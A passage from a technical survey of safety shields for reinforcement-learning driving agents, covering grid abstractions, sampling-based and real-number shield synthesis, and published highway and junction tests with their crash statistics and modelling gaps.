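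Their feedback refinement relation avoids both problems. Let F(x, u) be the set of positions and speeds that the car can reach in one step from x with action u, and let Q assign to each of them the cells that the shield might read there. For every x, every cell q in Q(x) and every action u that the model offers in q, the relation requires two things:

- The real car can also carry out u at x.
- Q(F(x, u)) ⊆ F_model(q, u), so the model includes every cell that the shield might read next.

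*Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) describes this relation as a special case of alternating simulation. Reissig and colleagues prove that when the relation holds, any controller for the model also works on the real system, with only the function Q between controller and system. A shield that looks up a cell in a table is this kind of controller. Reissig and colleagues also prove the converse, that the relation must hold if every controller for the model is to carry over this way.

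The definition handles sensor errors by letting Q assign several cells to one point. If the distance reading can be off by a metre, a car 29.5 metres from the stop line may receive label 5 or label 6, and the condition must hold for both. Treating the error as a random movement of the car instead can produce a controller that fails. In a counterexample by Reissig and colleagues, the sensor can confuse two states that need different actions. A program that models the confusion as movement finds a controller, because its model gives the controller the true state. On the real system, the controller can misread the state at every step and stay stuck forever.

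### The stop-line shield and a real car

Because the stop-line model applies each new speed from the start of the step, it underestimates the braking distance. For a car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 15 metres per second, the model and the real car compare like this:

| Second | Speed at start and end (m/s) | Distance in the model (m) | Real distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 → 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
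| Second | 10 → 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Third | 5 → 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Total | | 15 | 22.5 |

The model therefore counts (3,3), three cells from the line at top speed, as a winning state. A real car 15 metres from the line overruns it by 7.5 metres and crosses it at 8.7 metres per second (31 km/h). Label 3 covers distances up to 20 metres, but even a car at the far end of the cell overruns the line by 2.5 metres. The car can reach this state with the shield active, because the shield allows "hold" at 30 metres and top speed, and one second later the car is 15 metres from the line.

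In the model, braking at (3,3) always leads to (1,2). Real cars with this label start 15 to 20 metres from the line and are 2.5 to 7.5 metres from it one second later, so their new distance label can be 1 or 0. The fault is that the model lacks the transition to (0,2), a dangerous state.

The engineer repairs the model by entering both results and letting the environment choose between them. A car braking from 15 metres per second covers two and a half cells in the first second, so in the worst case the label falls by three. In the next two seconds it falls by at most two and then one. The car therefore needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells, or 30 metres. It travels only 22.5 metres while braking, and rounding adds the other 7.5, half a cell in each of the three steps.

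With cells of 2.5 metres, the car covers exactly 5, 3 and 1 cells in the same three seconds of braking, so no rounding is needed and the requirement falls to 22.5 metres. Smaller cells do not always help this much. With cells of 2 metres, the car covers 6.25, 3.75 and 1.25 cells, which the model must round up to 7, 4 and 2, so the requirement is 26 metres.

| Model | Distance needed to stop from 15 m/s (m) | Distance needed to hold 15 m/s for one more second (m) |
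|---|---|---|
| Original, 5-metre cells | 15 | 30 |
| Repaired, 5-metre cells | 30 | 45 |
| Repaired, 2-metre cells | 26 | 42 |
| Repaired, 2.5-metre cells | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| Exact physics | 22.5 | 37.5 |

The extra caution makes little difference here. Suppose an agent starts 50 metres from the line at top speed and always takes the fastest allowed action. It stops 2.5 metres short of the line with either the 5-metre or the 2.5-metre cells, taking six seconds with the larger cells and five with the smaller ones.

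Both repairs assume that the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s². On a damp road, the deceleration might be only 4 m/s², and the car would then need 15² / (2 · 4) = 28.1 metres to stop. The shield with 2.5-metre cells lets the car get as close as 22.5 metres to the line at top speed, so the car would cross the line at 6.7 m/s and stop 5.6 metres past it. The shield with 5-metre cells requires 30 metres, so the car would still stop in time if it braked all the way. It would do so only because the coarser rounding happened to leave a margin, which the finer grid removed.

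The engineer can instead build the weaker brakes into the model by letting the environment choose any deceleration between 4 and 5 m/s². The size of the speed cells then matters too. A car braking from 15 m/s is travelling at 10 to 11 m/s after one second. If the model rounds speeds up to multiples of 5 m/s, 11 becomes 15, so braking may appear to have no effect. The environment can repeat this at every step, so the only winning states are those in which the car is stationary. With speed cells of 1 m/s, the worst case is a car that slows from 15 m/s to 11, 7, 3 and 0. It covers 13, 9, 5 and 1.1 metres in successive steps, which the model rounds up to 6, 4, 2 and 1 cells of 2.5 metres. The required distance is therefore 32.5 metres, which is enough for every deceleration in the assumed range. At 3 m/s² the car would need 37.5 metres, and the proof would fail again.

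### Calculating where a real car can go

A textbook formula gives the transitions for straight braking, but a car that steers, skids or has a delayed engine response needs a more general method. For each cell and action, the program has to find every cell the car can reach from at least one point in the starting cell.

Reissig and colleagues do this by simulating one point of the cell, such as its centre, and calculating how far any path that starts elsewhere in the cell can drift from that simulation. They call the limit on this drift a growth bound. At (3,3), the centre of the distance cell is 17.5 metres from the line, and braking takes a car that starts there to 5 metres. Since the speed is exact, cars that start within 2.5 metres of the centre end within 2.5 metres of that point. The reachable set runs from 2.5 to 7.5 metres and touches cells 0 and 1, so the method finds the missing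 transition. If the speed were uncertain by half a metre per second, the bound would grow from 2.5 to 3 metres. The method can also include disturbances such as wind, if the engineer can bound their size.

Such a calculation errs on the safe side, because it may list cells that the car never reaches but includes every cell it can reach. An exact answer is impossible for some systems. Brorholt and colleagues (2023) point out that the problem is undecidable for equations of motion that contain functions such as sine, so no algorithm can solve it in every case.

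They therefore sample n evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, simulate each point for one step, and record a transition to every cell that at least one simulation reaches. They prove that a shield carries over to the continuous system if no transitions are missing. Because sampling can miss some, they say this method cannot give hard guarantees.

In the stop-line example, if the program samples only the middle of each 5-metre cell, braking from (3,3) takes the car from 17.5 metres to exactly 5, which is cell 1. For braking and holding, this sampling reproduces the faulty model that lets the car run the red light. Sampling both ends of the cell gives both possible results. This is enough here because the ends are the extreme cases, but in a system with sudden changes the extreme case may lie in the middle.

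Their main test was such a system. A player has to keep a ball bouncing and decides ten times per second whether to hit it. The ball loses a random share of its speed at every bounce. Besides testing their shields with a random agent, Brorholt and colleagues computed a rigorous shield with JuliaReach, a program that calculates reachable sets which are guaranteed to be large enough:

| Method | Cells | Time to compute the shield | Result |
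|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 2 points per dimension | 0.9 million | 2 minutes | Unsafe run found |
| Sampling, 4 points per dimension | 0.9 million | 2 minutes | No unsafe run |
| Sampling, 4 points per dimension | 3.6 million | 19 minutes | No unsafe run |
| JuliaReach, coarser time steps | 3.6 million | 24.5 hours | No shield for the starting state |
| JuliaReach, finer time steps | 3.6 million | 41 hours | Safe by construction |

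The rigorous method took about 130 times as long as sampling on the same grid. It also failed when the time steps or cells were too coarse, because it added so many impossible transitions that the game appeared unwinnable from the start. The two finished shields largely agreed, though the rigorous one was slightly more cautious.

For the sampled shields that had no unsafe runs, Brorholt and colleagues report with 99% confidence that at least 99.9999% of runs are safe. Each run lasts two minutes, so this result allows up to one violation in about 33,000 hours of play. At that rate, ten thousand cars each driving an hour a day could together break a rule every three or four days. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but more test runs can only lower the upper bound and cannot prove that the rate is zero.

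In a separate check with 100 million random moves of the ball, three points per dimension were enough for the model to contain more than 99% of the moves, provided that the cells were not too large. If 1% of the moves were missing, a run of 1,200 decisions would include about 12 of them, so the safety record must be good partly because most missing moves do no harm. Brorholt and colleagues similarly explain that the cells are coarse compared with the errors, so small mistakes seldom change the solution of the game.

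They found no unsafe runs in the cruise control task, an industrial voltage converter or an oil pump, which implies, at the same confidence, that at least 99.9995% of runs are safe. The pump has the most dimensions, and its shield took the longest to compute, at almost five and a half hours.

For the converter, sampling two points per dimension on the coarsest grid produced a shield that passed all its tests. With three or four points, the program reported that no shield existed for the starting state. The extra samples had evidently revealed transitions that the first model lacked. The first shield was therefore not a valid solution of the game on that grid, although no test run showed this. Doubling the number of samples and solving the game again takes little effort and can reveal this problem.

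### Sampling and compact shields in Uppaal Coshy

Uppaal Coshy, the 2025 tool by Brorholt and colleagues, automates the sampling. Their 2023 method treated random quantities as extra dimensions, which they sampled systematically and by hand for each model. The tool instead simulates every sampled point m times and lets the simulator draw the random values.

This procedure can miss rare events. Suppose the brakes fail in 1% of attempts. With three points for distance, three for speed and m = 20, the program runs 180 simulations per cell and action. The probability that none of them includes a failure is 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16%, so the shield would treat the brakes as perfect in roughly one cell in six. If the brakes failed once in 10,000 attempts, the shield would treat them as perfect in about 98% of cells. An engineer who needs an absolute shield should model such failures as explicit choices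 of the environment.

The tool also lets the user leave variables out of the grid and fixes them at their initial values. If the model starts on a dry road and the user omits the road surface, the tool computes a shield for dry roads only, whereas a sound abstraction would also allow for wet ones. Brorholt and colleagues warn that carelessly omitting variables can make a shield unsound. They consider it appropriate to omit a variable that always has the same value when the agent acts, or one that only tracks performance.

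Coshy stores the merged shield as a decision tree. Each inner node compares one variable with a constant, such as "speed below 10", and each leaf holds a set of allowed actions. To build the tree, Coshy starts with one cell and extends it step by step into a larger rectangle, stopping when the rectangle would include a cell with different allowed actions, overlap a finished rectangle or cut another region into awkward pieces. Building the tree for the ball, which has more than a million cells, took 53 seconds.

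Any errors that missing transitions caused in the grid carry over to the tree. As evidence of safety, Brorholt and colleagues ran each shield 10,000 times without a violation. For the ball, they put the probability of an unsafe run at no more than 0.053% with 99% confidence. This bound is much weaker than the one from 2023 because they made fewer runs.

### Shields that work with real numbers

Instead of refining the grid, an engineer can avoid it. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, extend LTL so that a formula can contain comparisons between numbers in place of simple facts. For the stop line, such a formula could be

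G (v² ≤ 10d → (v + a)² ≤ 10(d − v − a/2))

Here d is the exact distance in metres, v is the speed in metres per second, and a is the acceleration for the next second, between −5 and 5 m/s². The left side holds if the car can still stop in time, since its braking distance is v²/10. The right side requires that it can still stop after the next step, which full braking always achieves. At 30 metres and 15 metres per second, braking at about 2.3 m/s² or more is enough, whereas the grid shield with 2.5-metre cells allows only full braking.

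The program uses Boolean abstraction to turn this formula into ordinary LTL. It replaces each comparison with a yes/no variable and adds a formula that lists which combinations of values the car can bring about. The car can make the right side true by braking or false by holding when it is close to the line, but the right side is true whatever the car does when it is far away. This reduces infinitely many distances and speeds to a few kinds of situation, so a standard program can solve the game. A shield exists for the original formula if and only if one exists for the simplified version.

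On the road, the shield first identifies the kind of situation it is in. It then determines which comparisons must be true, and a solver finds a number that satisfies them. The solver can look for the safe number closest to the agent's proposal. In one step of a small example from the paper, two rules together require the output to be greater than 9 and at most 10. The agent proposes 11, and the shield corrects it to 10, the only integer that obeys both rules. A grid with wider cells could not have singled out this value.

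Rodríguez and colleagues describe two ways to build a shield. One uses a single controller, which picks one pattern of true and false comparisons at each step and overrides any proposal that does not match it, even a safe one. The other uses the whole winning region and accepts every safe pattern, but takes longer to compute. They prove that both shields enforce the formula with any agent. The proof requires a type of arithmetic in which an algorithm can decide every statement of the form "there are values of some variables such that, for all values of the others, …". Real-number arithmetic with addition and multiplication meets this requirement.

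On 13 specifications from an earlier method, their shield took an average of 0.157 milliseconds to produce an output, while the earlier method took 0.557 milliseconds. A car travelling at 15 metres per second moves about 2 millimetres in 0.157 milliseconds.

The theorem is about the formula, which contains all the physics. If the brakes can decelerate the vehicle at only 4 m/s², the factor 10 should be 8, but the proof would not reveal the error. The program also doesn't model how the distance in the next reading depends on the current speed. It accepts every reading as possible, so the engineer has to check separately that satisfying the right side of the formula makes the left side true one second later.

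Writing the motion into the formula would be more natural, as "the new distance is the old distance minus the distance covered". Such a formula compares numbers from two different moments, and no algorithm can decide for every formula of this kind whether a shield exists. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) identify a class for which the question is decidable. In this class, the current readings and the action fully determine the next values that matter for the rules, so the engineer can replace a statement about the past with one about the next step. A rule that depends on an unpredictable gust of wind is outside this class.

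Kim and colleagues aim to build a "proper shield", which has a safe action for every possible observation and every state of its memory. Before the robot starts, a program checks whether such a shield is possible under the rules. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to cross an unfamiliar room. The robot observed 30 values, including distances measured along 23 laser rays, and had two continuous controls, for turning and moving. Some rules prevented collisions, for example by forbidding a right turn when an obstacle was too close on certain rays. Another rule kept the robot from repeating the same action in the same place, because a robot that only avoids collisions may go back and forth forever.

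The rule against repetition shows why the check is useful. If the shield remembers many past actions, it may eventually block every action. With a memory of 100 steps and the range of actions divided into only 3 cells, this happened in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 cells it never happened, but the check showed that it still could. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues write in their work on explanations that specifications for infinitely many states are usually unrealizable at first, so an engineer should expect the check to fail a few times.

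Over 500 runs per agent, the fully trained agents collided in about 3% of runs without a shield and in none with one. With all the rules and a solver that searched for the closest safe action, their success rate rose slightly, from 87–88% to 90–92%. An agent without access to the laser readings collided in 78% of runs without a shield and in about 1% with the full shield. Kim and colleagues attribute these remaining collisions to the robot's limited view and say that more rays would prevent them. The proof guarantees an action that satisfies the rules, but the rules cover only what the rays detect.

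This robot is easier to protect than a car because it has no momentum. Each action sets how far it turns and moves, so a rule about the next step is enough to prevent a collision. Such a rule would allow a car 25 metres from the stop line to hold its speed, because one second later it would still be in front of the line, but by then it could no longer stop in time. The engineer has to add the braking distance to the formula by hand, as in the stop-line formula above. A grid-based program computes this margin automatically when it solves the game.

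The check can also be too strict, because it covers states that a shielded agent never reaches. Without the condition v² ≤ 10d, the stop-line rule would fail the check, since no safe action exists for a car 15 metres from the line at top speed. According to the appendix to the 2024 version, the time needed to find a safe alternative remains an open problem. Kim and colleagues limit the time for finding the closest safe action and fall back on any safe action if time runs out, but the search for that fallback has no time limit.

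### Choosing a method for a car

| Method | What the proof covers | Size of the published tests | Source of extra caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with rigorous reachable sets | Every movement that the assumed equations allow | Ball with 3.6 million cells, 41 hours | Rounding, and transitions that never occur |
| Grid with sampling | Nothing with certainty, since transitions may be missing | Up to 7 million cells, minutes to hours | Rounding |
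| LTL modulo theories | The formula, for all numerical readings | 13 specifications, 0.157 ms per output | Harmless actions that the single-controller version overrides |
| Realizable continuous-space shield | The formula, and a safe action for every observation | 30 observed values and 2 controls, no bound on response time | States that the agent never reaches |

Only the grid methods compute how early a car has to brake, but the number of cells grows so fast with each added variable that they suit only problems with a few variables. The number-based methods handle many more readings and leave the agent finer control, but the engineer has to supply the safety margin and prove that it is large enough.

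For stopping at a line or following another car, a rigorous grid seems practical. These tasks need few variables, and because the car moves in a straight line, the engineer can calculate the reachable cells with simple formulas instead of a program like JuliaReach. For a car that also steers, sampling works well for trying out different grids, since each attempt takes minutes. Once a grid gives a usable shield, the engineer can recompute its transitions with the rigorous method. Forty-one hours is acceptable for this calculation because the engineer runs it only once, before the car goes into service.

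## Testing shielded agents in traffic scenarios

A proof about a shield covers only the behaviour the engineer modelled. Tests in traffic that someone else has programmed or recorded can reveal what the model lacks. Such tests became easier to compare in June 2025, when ABZ, a conference on formal methods for designing hardware and software, set a challenge in which several groups worked on the same kind of learned agent on a simulated highway.

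### The ABZ 2025 highway challenge

The challenge uses highway-env, the simulator that also runs the Farama Foundation's highway task. The ego car drives on a highway with one or three lanes and must not collide. The agent observes its own position and speed and those of the four closest vehicles in front, up to 200 metres away. It can speed up, slow down or change nothing, and with three lanes it can also move left or right.

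The organisers supplied two agents for each road, all trained with deep Q-learning. The base agent received rewards for speed and keeping right, and penalties for collisions. The adversarial agent received rewards for speed, frequent lane changes and collisions.

The challenge document also suggests a safe distance, which comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving by Shalev-Shwartz and others:

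d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car can accelerate at up to a and brake at b_r, and the front car can brake at up to b_f. The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car accelerates fully until it responds. If the result is negative, the safe distance is 0. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, ρ is 1 s, a and b_r are 5 m/s², and b_f is 8 m/s², the safe distance is 20 + 2.5 + 62.5 − 25 = 60 metres.

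*Rigorous State-Based Methods* (Leuschel and Ishikawa, 2025) contains five entries to the challenge, three of which put a safeguard around a learned agent. A fourth treats RSS in process algebra, a notation for systems whose parts run at the same time. The fifth, *On The Road Again (Safely)* (Betancourt and Castiglioni, 2025), uses large numbers of simulated runs to analyse how well a highway driver copes with disturbances. It also discusses checking learned agents this way, which measures safety but does not enforce it.

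### Overriding the agent when the gap is too small

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues built a post-posed shield with a fixed substitute action, "slower", which replaces the agent's choice whenever the gap to the car in front is no larger than the RSS distance. They wrote the rules as an abstract state machine, a finite-state machine whose states can hold any kind of data, and ran it beside the simulator using the Asmeta toolset.

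The single-lane tests used three versions. The "slower" version uses the RSS distance for the current speeds. The "super safe" version always uses the distance for a car at top speed behind a stationary one. The "faster" version is the "slower" one with an added rule that makes the car speed up when the gap is much larger than necessary, for example 70% larger. The three-lane tests used the "faster" version with a further rule that moves the car one lane to the right whenever that lane is free.

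Each combination of road, agent and version ran 50 times at one decision per second and 50 times at two, for up to 100 simulated seconds. There were 210 crashes in 400 runs without the shield and one crash in 800 runs with it. Without the shield, the adversarial agents crashed in all 200 of their runs, while the base agents crashed in 10 of 200, all on three lanes. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the shield can restrain an agent that is trying to crash.

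The only crash with the shield happened on a three-lane road at one decision per second. The simulator reports only the four closest vehicles in front, and these did not include the nearest car in the ego car's own lane until the ego car had overtaken a vehicle in another lane. By then it was too late to brake. With two decisions per second, there were no crashes in the original 50 runs or in 50 extra ones, but 100 runs without a crash are still compatible with a crash rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence.

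On the single lane, at one decision per second, the versions differed greatly in how far the car got:

| Version | Base agent: distance | Base agent: decisions changed | Adversarial agent: distance | Adversarial agent: decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.97 km | – | 0.08 km, then a crash | – |
| Super safe | 0.08 km | 15% | 1.34 km | 63% |
| Slower | 0.89 km | 21% | 1.47 km | 51% |
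| Faster | 1.44 km | 40% | 1.47 km | 51% |

With the "super safe" shield, the base agent covered only 80 metres in 100 seconds. The shield braked until the car in front was out of range, then switched off, as it does whenever no car is visible ahead. The base agent tends to slow down on an empty road, so it came to a halt, while the adversarial agent, which always tries to accelerate, drove on. The "faster" shield corrects the base agent's slowness by overriding safe actions, which a shield with minimal interference would never do.

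The shield took at most about 6 seconds of computing time per run, or roughly 30 milliseconds per decision.

Bombarda and colleagues also tried to verify their rules before the test drives. They began with LTL formulas, which their model checker could not prove. It did prove similar statements written as invariants, for example that the output is "slower" whenever the gap is at most the RSS distance. This confirms that the program follows its rule. Whether the rule prevents collisions depends on the RSS formula and on what "slower" does to the car.

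### Checking each action up to the next decision

Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in Autonomous Driving Through Online Model Checking*, let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. At each decision, their program copies the observed positions and speeds into a formal model of the traffic. It then checks the actions in ranked order, searching the model for any way an action could break the safety rule before the next decision. The car carries out the first action for which the search finds no violation.

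The safety rule requires that the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, never fall below two seconds. This threshold matches a Japanese safety standard and United Nations guidelines on collision warnings. Tran and colleagues report that the shield prevented collisions on both roads and reduced driving efficiency only slightly.

They keep the search short, arguing that the car only has to be safe until the next check. This argument has the same gap as the example of the car heading for a cliff. Suppose the ego car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary car 90 metres away, can brake at 5 m/s², and makes one decision per second. If it holds its speed, it will be 60 metres away at the next decision. The time to collision will then be exactly two seconds, so the action passes the check. But the car needs 90 metres to stop, so even with full braking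 from that point, it will hit the other car at about 17 metres per second.

With these brakes, two seconds are enough only at speeds up to 20 metres per second, where the car needs 40 metres to stop and has 40 metres left. A higher threshold or a longer search would fix this. Traffic in highway-env rarely brakes hard, so tests in its ordinary traffic are unlikely to reveal the problem.

### A collision proof in differential dynamic logic

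Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved that a car obeying certain conditions never collides on a single lane, however long the trip. Their proof uses differential dynamic logic rather than LTL. This logic describes a system as a program that combines decisions with differential equations for the motion between them. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of the program α. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks such proofs.

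The study is still relevant to shields built from automata. "The cars never touch" would be an ordinary safety specification in LTL. The proof identifies a set of states in which the car can stay safe, which serves as the winning region. It also replaces the table of allowed actions with a formula for testing which actions keep the car in that set. Any problem that arises when the formula is applied in the simulator could also arise with a table.

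In the model, the other car may accelerate or brake within its physical limits at any moment. The ego car makes a new decision at least every T seconds, though not necessarily at regular intervals. It can always brake at b_min, while the other car may brake as hard as b_max. If the ego car is behind, it has to satisfy the stopping-distance condition

x_e + v_e² / (2b_min) + L < x_f + v_f² / (2b_max)

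where x_e and x_f are the positions of the ego car and the car in front, v_e and v_f are their speeds, and L is the length of a car. The left side is where the ego car would stop, plus one car length. The right side is where the front car would stop if it braked as hard as possible.

Braking at b_min or harder preserves this condition. Any other action with an acceleration a uses up some of the room before the car can decide again. During T seconds the car covers v_e·T + a·T²/2, and its new speed also changes its braking distance. Together, these effects require extra room of

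(1 + a / b_min) · (v_e·T + a·T²/2)

(If the car would come to a stop within the T seconds, the condition uses the point where it stops.) For the example with both cars at 20 metres per second, this gives three different limits:

| Action | Gap must exceed |
|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 15 m |
| Hold speed | 35 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 60 m |

The minimum gap for accelerating equals the RSS distance, because both are calculated by assuming full acceleration until the next decision. At a gap of 50 metres, the Asmeta shield would make the car brake, whereas the per-action condition also lets it hold its speed. Checking each action separately therefore interferes less than applying a single limit to all actions.

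Prebet and colleagues also proved the mirrored case, in which the ego car leads and must be able to accelerate away from the car behind. Their experiments cover only the case in which the ego car follows.

### 996 crashes in 1,000 runs

The experiments used a neural network trained to choose between braking, idling (no acceleration) and accelerating. They compared two safeguards based on the same formula. One is an override, a post-posed shield that makes the car brake if the network's choice fails the test.

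The other safeguard, justified speculative control, is a preemptive shield that Fulton and Platzer introduced in 2018. It tests every action and picks the one that the network rates highest among those that pass. It can run both during and after training. In its full form, it also includes a model monitor, which checks whether the surroundings are behaving as the model allows. When they aren't, the proof no longer applies and the shield stops restricting the agent, as in the paradise states of a safety game.

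All runs began in states that satisfied the stopping-distance condition. In one set, the simulator controlled the front car as usual. In the other, the front car made an emergency stop, and the ego car could brake only at b_min. The table shows the results of 1,000 runs for each combination, including the figures for ordinary traffic from Prebet and colleagues' conference slides:

| Front car | Measure | No safeguard | Override | Masking |
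|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Crashes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary traffic | Average reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Emergency stop | Crashes | 996 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency stop | Average reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |

The network had a perfect record in ordinary traffic but crashed in almost every run in which the front car braked hard. Testing only in ordinary traffic would have missed these crashes. Either safeguard prevented all of them and tripled the reward.

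In ordinary traffic, masking did not reduce the reward, while the override reduced it by about 5%, probably because the override always brakes when it rejects an action, even if idling would have been safe. The car idled in 6.3% of the time steps with masking and never with the override.

Prebet and colleagues also searched for every state in which the unprotected network would choose an unsafe action. The search took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of such states. Simulations started from examples in these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the front car braked, they produced 3,593 crashes. The 1,000 random runs had therefore missed dangerous situations even in ordinary traffic.

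The researchers trace the network's failure to its training. The simulator moves the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, which was built to study congestion, and these cars rarely brake hard. Training also seems to have started from only a small part of the possible situations. The ego car always had its strongest brakes in training, so the network never learned to allow for weaker ones.

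A second network was trained under harsher conditions. In each decision round, a car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80% of the runs started in states that satisfied the condition. The harsher training helped, and this network had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking front car. It did not replace a shield, because the exhaustive search still found 11,059 unsafe regions, this time with up to five cars on the road. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with braking cars.

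### Where the simulator departs from the model

The study also found several differences between the simulator and the written specification of the challenge. The most surprising is that the "brake" action can make the car speed up. In the setting used for the supplied agents, the agent raises or lowers a target speed in steps of 5 metres per second, and a simple controller brings the car to that speed. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15, so the car still speeds up. Similarly, the action for going faster can slow the car down.

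A shield that relies on braking is then unsafe, however good its proof. Prebet and colleagues switched to a setting with direct control and trained new networks. That setting can also be misconfigured. It takes the minimum and maximum acceleration as a pair of numbers, so if the user enters a list of three accelerations, such as −5, 0 and 5, the simulator uses the first two as the range and the car can never accelerate. Bombarda and colleagues used the supplied agents, so their "slower" command presumably had the original flaw, although this evidently caused few crashes, if any.

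The simulator also sometimes produced speeds outside the specified range. Justified speculative control treats such speeds as outside the model and would have switched the shield off, so the researchers widened the permitted range in the test. A shield stored as a table has the same problem with out-of-range speeds. The stop-line table, for instance, has no row for speed 4.

The model monitor caused more trouble because the simulated traffic differed from the model so often that the full monitor would have disabled the shield in most situations. Prebet and colleagues therefore reduced it to a check that the car is still in the set of safe states. This was sensible, but it means the shield was acting in situations that the proof does not strictly cover. The evidence of safety is therefore partly experimental. The 1,000 runs without a crash limit the crash rate under those test conditions to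 about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

Finally, some crashes were artifacts of the simulator. Even an emergency stop did not prevent 181 of the second network's crashes in ordinary traffic and 40 of its crashes with braking cars, although according to the proof it should have. These crashes occurred because the simulator calculates motion in short steps and keeps speed constant during each one. With smaller steps, they disappeared, while almost all the crashes caused by the network's own choices remained.

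The stop-line car, braking at 5 m/s² from 15 m/s, needs 22.5 metres to stop. If the simulator makes ten steps per second and uses the speed at the start of each step, the car takes 23.25 metres, so a car with exactly enough room overshoots the line by 75 centimetres. At 100 steps per second, the overshoot falls to 7.5 centimetres. The original stop-line model had the opposite error and made the braking distance too short.

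When a model and a simulator give different results, either can be wrong. Prebet and colleagues trusted the model because the challenge had a written specification, but they note that such documentation may not always be available. They conclude that highway-env in its current form is not a reliable basis for training safe driving networks.

### Recorded traffic on German roads

Testing on recorded traffic avoids the question of whether simulated drivers behave realistically. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff used the highD dataset, which contains traffic from six places on German motorways. They replaced one vehicle in each recording with the ego car and tasked the agent with reaching the original vehicle's final position. A typical scenario lasts about 12.5 seconds.

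The agent chooses between continuing in its lane and changing to the left or right. Before each choice, a program calculates every place the surrounding vehicles could reach, given their physical limits and traffic rules such as the ban on reversing. It also plans a path for each action and adds full braking at the end. An action is safe if its path stays clear of all those places and ends in a state from which the car can remain safe indefinitely. A mask removes unsafe actions. If no safe action is left, an adaptive cruise control with its own safety proof takes over.

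In an early result from 2020, on roads where all traffic moves in the same direction, agents with this mask caused no collisions during training or testing. They also learned faster than agents without it, which needed three million training steps.

City junctions turned out to be much harder. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, reports a similar test on the inD dataset, with recordings from Aachen. The program finds the zone where another vehicle's possible paths cross the ego car's lane, and the earliest time at which that vehicle could get there. From that time on, the zone counts as occupied. The test used about 4,800 scenarios from two crossroads and a T-junction. The table shows how often the agent reached its goal on scenarios it had not trained on, with the rate of collisions it caused in brackets:

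| Protection | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| In lanes only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| At intersections only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |

Only the agents with both kinds of protection caused no collisions, but they reached the goal in less than a third of the scenarios. Lane protection helped the agent arrive at the two crossroads, probably because it had fewer bad actions to try. Most of the drop in goals reached came from the intersections. The program assumes that any vehicle that could enter the ego car's path may do so, even if it has to give way, so the ego car often waits until its time runs out. Krasowski expects that adding right-of-way rules would help. In a safety game, these rules would be an assumption about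 the environment, and it would fail whenever a driver ignored a give-way sign.

The test was also easier than driving through a real junction. It left out pedestrians and cyclists, and the program had the exact position and speed of every vehicle. A fourth location, a more complex T-junction, was dropped because, without information about signs and traffic lights, the shielded agent mostly stood still there.

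In tests on recorded traffic, the other cars follow their original paths whatever the ego car does. If the ego car brakes where the original driver did not, the car behind may drive into it. The collision rates above exclude such cases. Excluding them is fair to the agent, but the test cannot show how drivers would react to a car that brakes so often.

Krasowski also tested two general methods for safe reinforcement learning on hardware and confirmed that they can run in real time. The driving results, however, come from the recordings. To work in a real car, the junction method would have to run faster and account for pedestrians, cyclists and all the urban traffic rules.

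### How far ahead each method checks

None of these safeguards solves a safety game. They differ in how they deal with the future:

| Safeguard | What it checks at each decision | How it covers later danger |
|---|---|---|
| Asmeta shield | The present gap | The RSS formula includes the stopping distance |
| Online model checking | Possible states up to the next decision | Only through the two-second threshold |
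| KeYmaera X study | The present state and each action | The proof covers trips of any length |
| Tests on highD and inD | All places other vehicles can reach during the planned path | The path ends in a safe state, with a fallback ready |

The Asmeta shield only applies a rule to the current situation, and it works as well as it does because the rule already includes the braking distance. The formula in the KeYmaera X study also includes the braking distance, but a theorem prover has confirmed that this formula is sufficient. For rules without a known formula, such as a limit on lane changes combined with a safe distance, an engineer would need to solve a game or construct a new proof.

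Krasowski's programs use reachable sets to compute possible futures from scratch at each decision. As in a game, other drivers may do anything within their limits. However, the ego car's planned path is fixed, so that one path must be safe against every movement the other drivers could make. In a game, the car can respond to what another driver does, which may allow it to enter a junction that a fixed plan would rule out.

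### How to judge a test

The runs should start inside the winning region. A stop-line car that starts two cells from the line at top speed will cross it with any shield, so the run doesn't test the shield. Prebet and colleagues drew random starting states and kept those that satisfied their condition, but they had to thin out the traffic to find enough of them. A report should therefore state how the selection changed the traffic. The runs should also include starts close to the edge of the winning region, where a small error in the model matters most.

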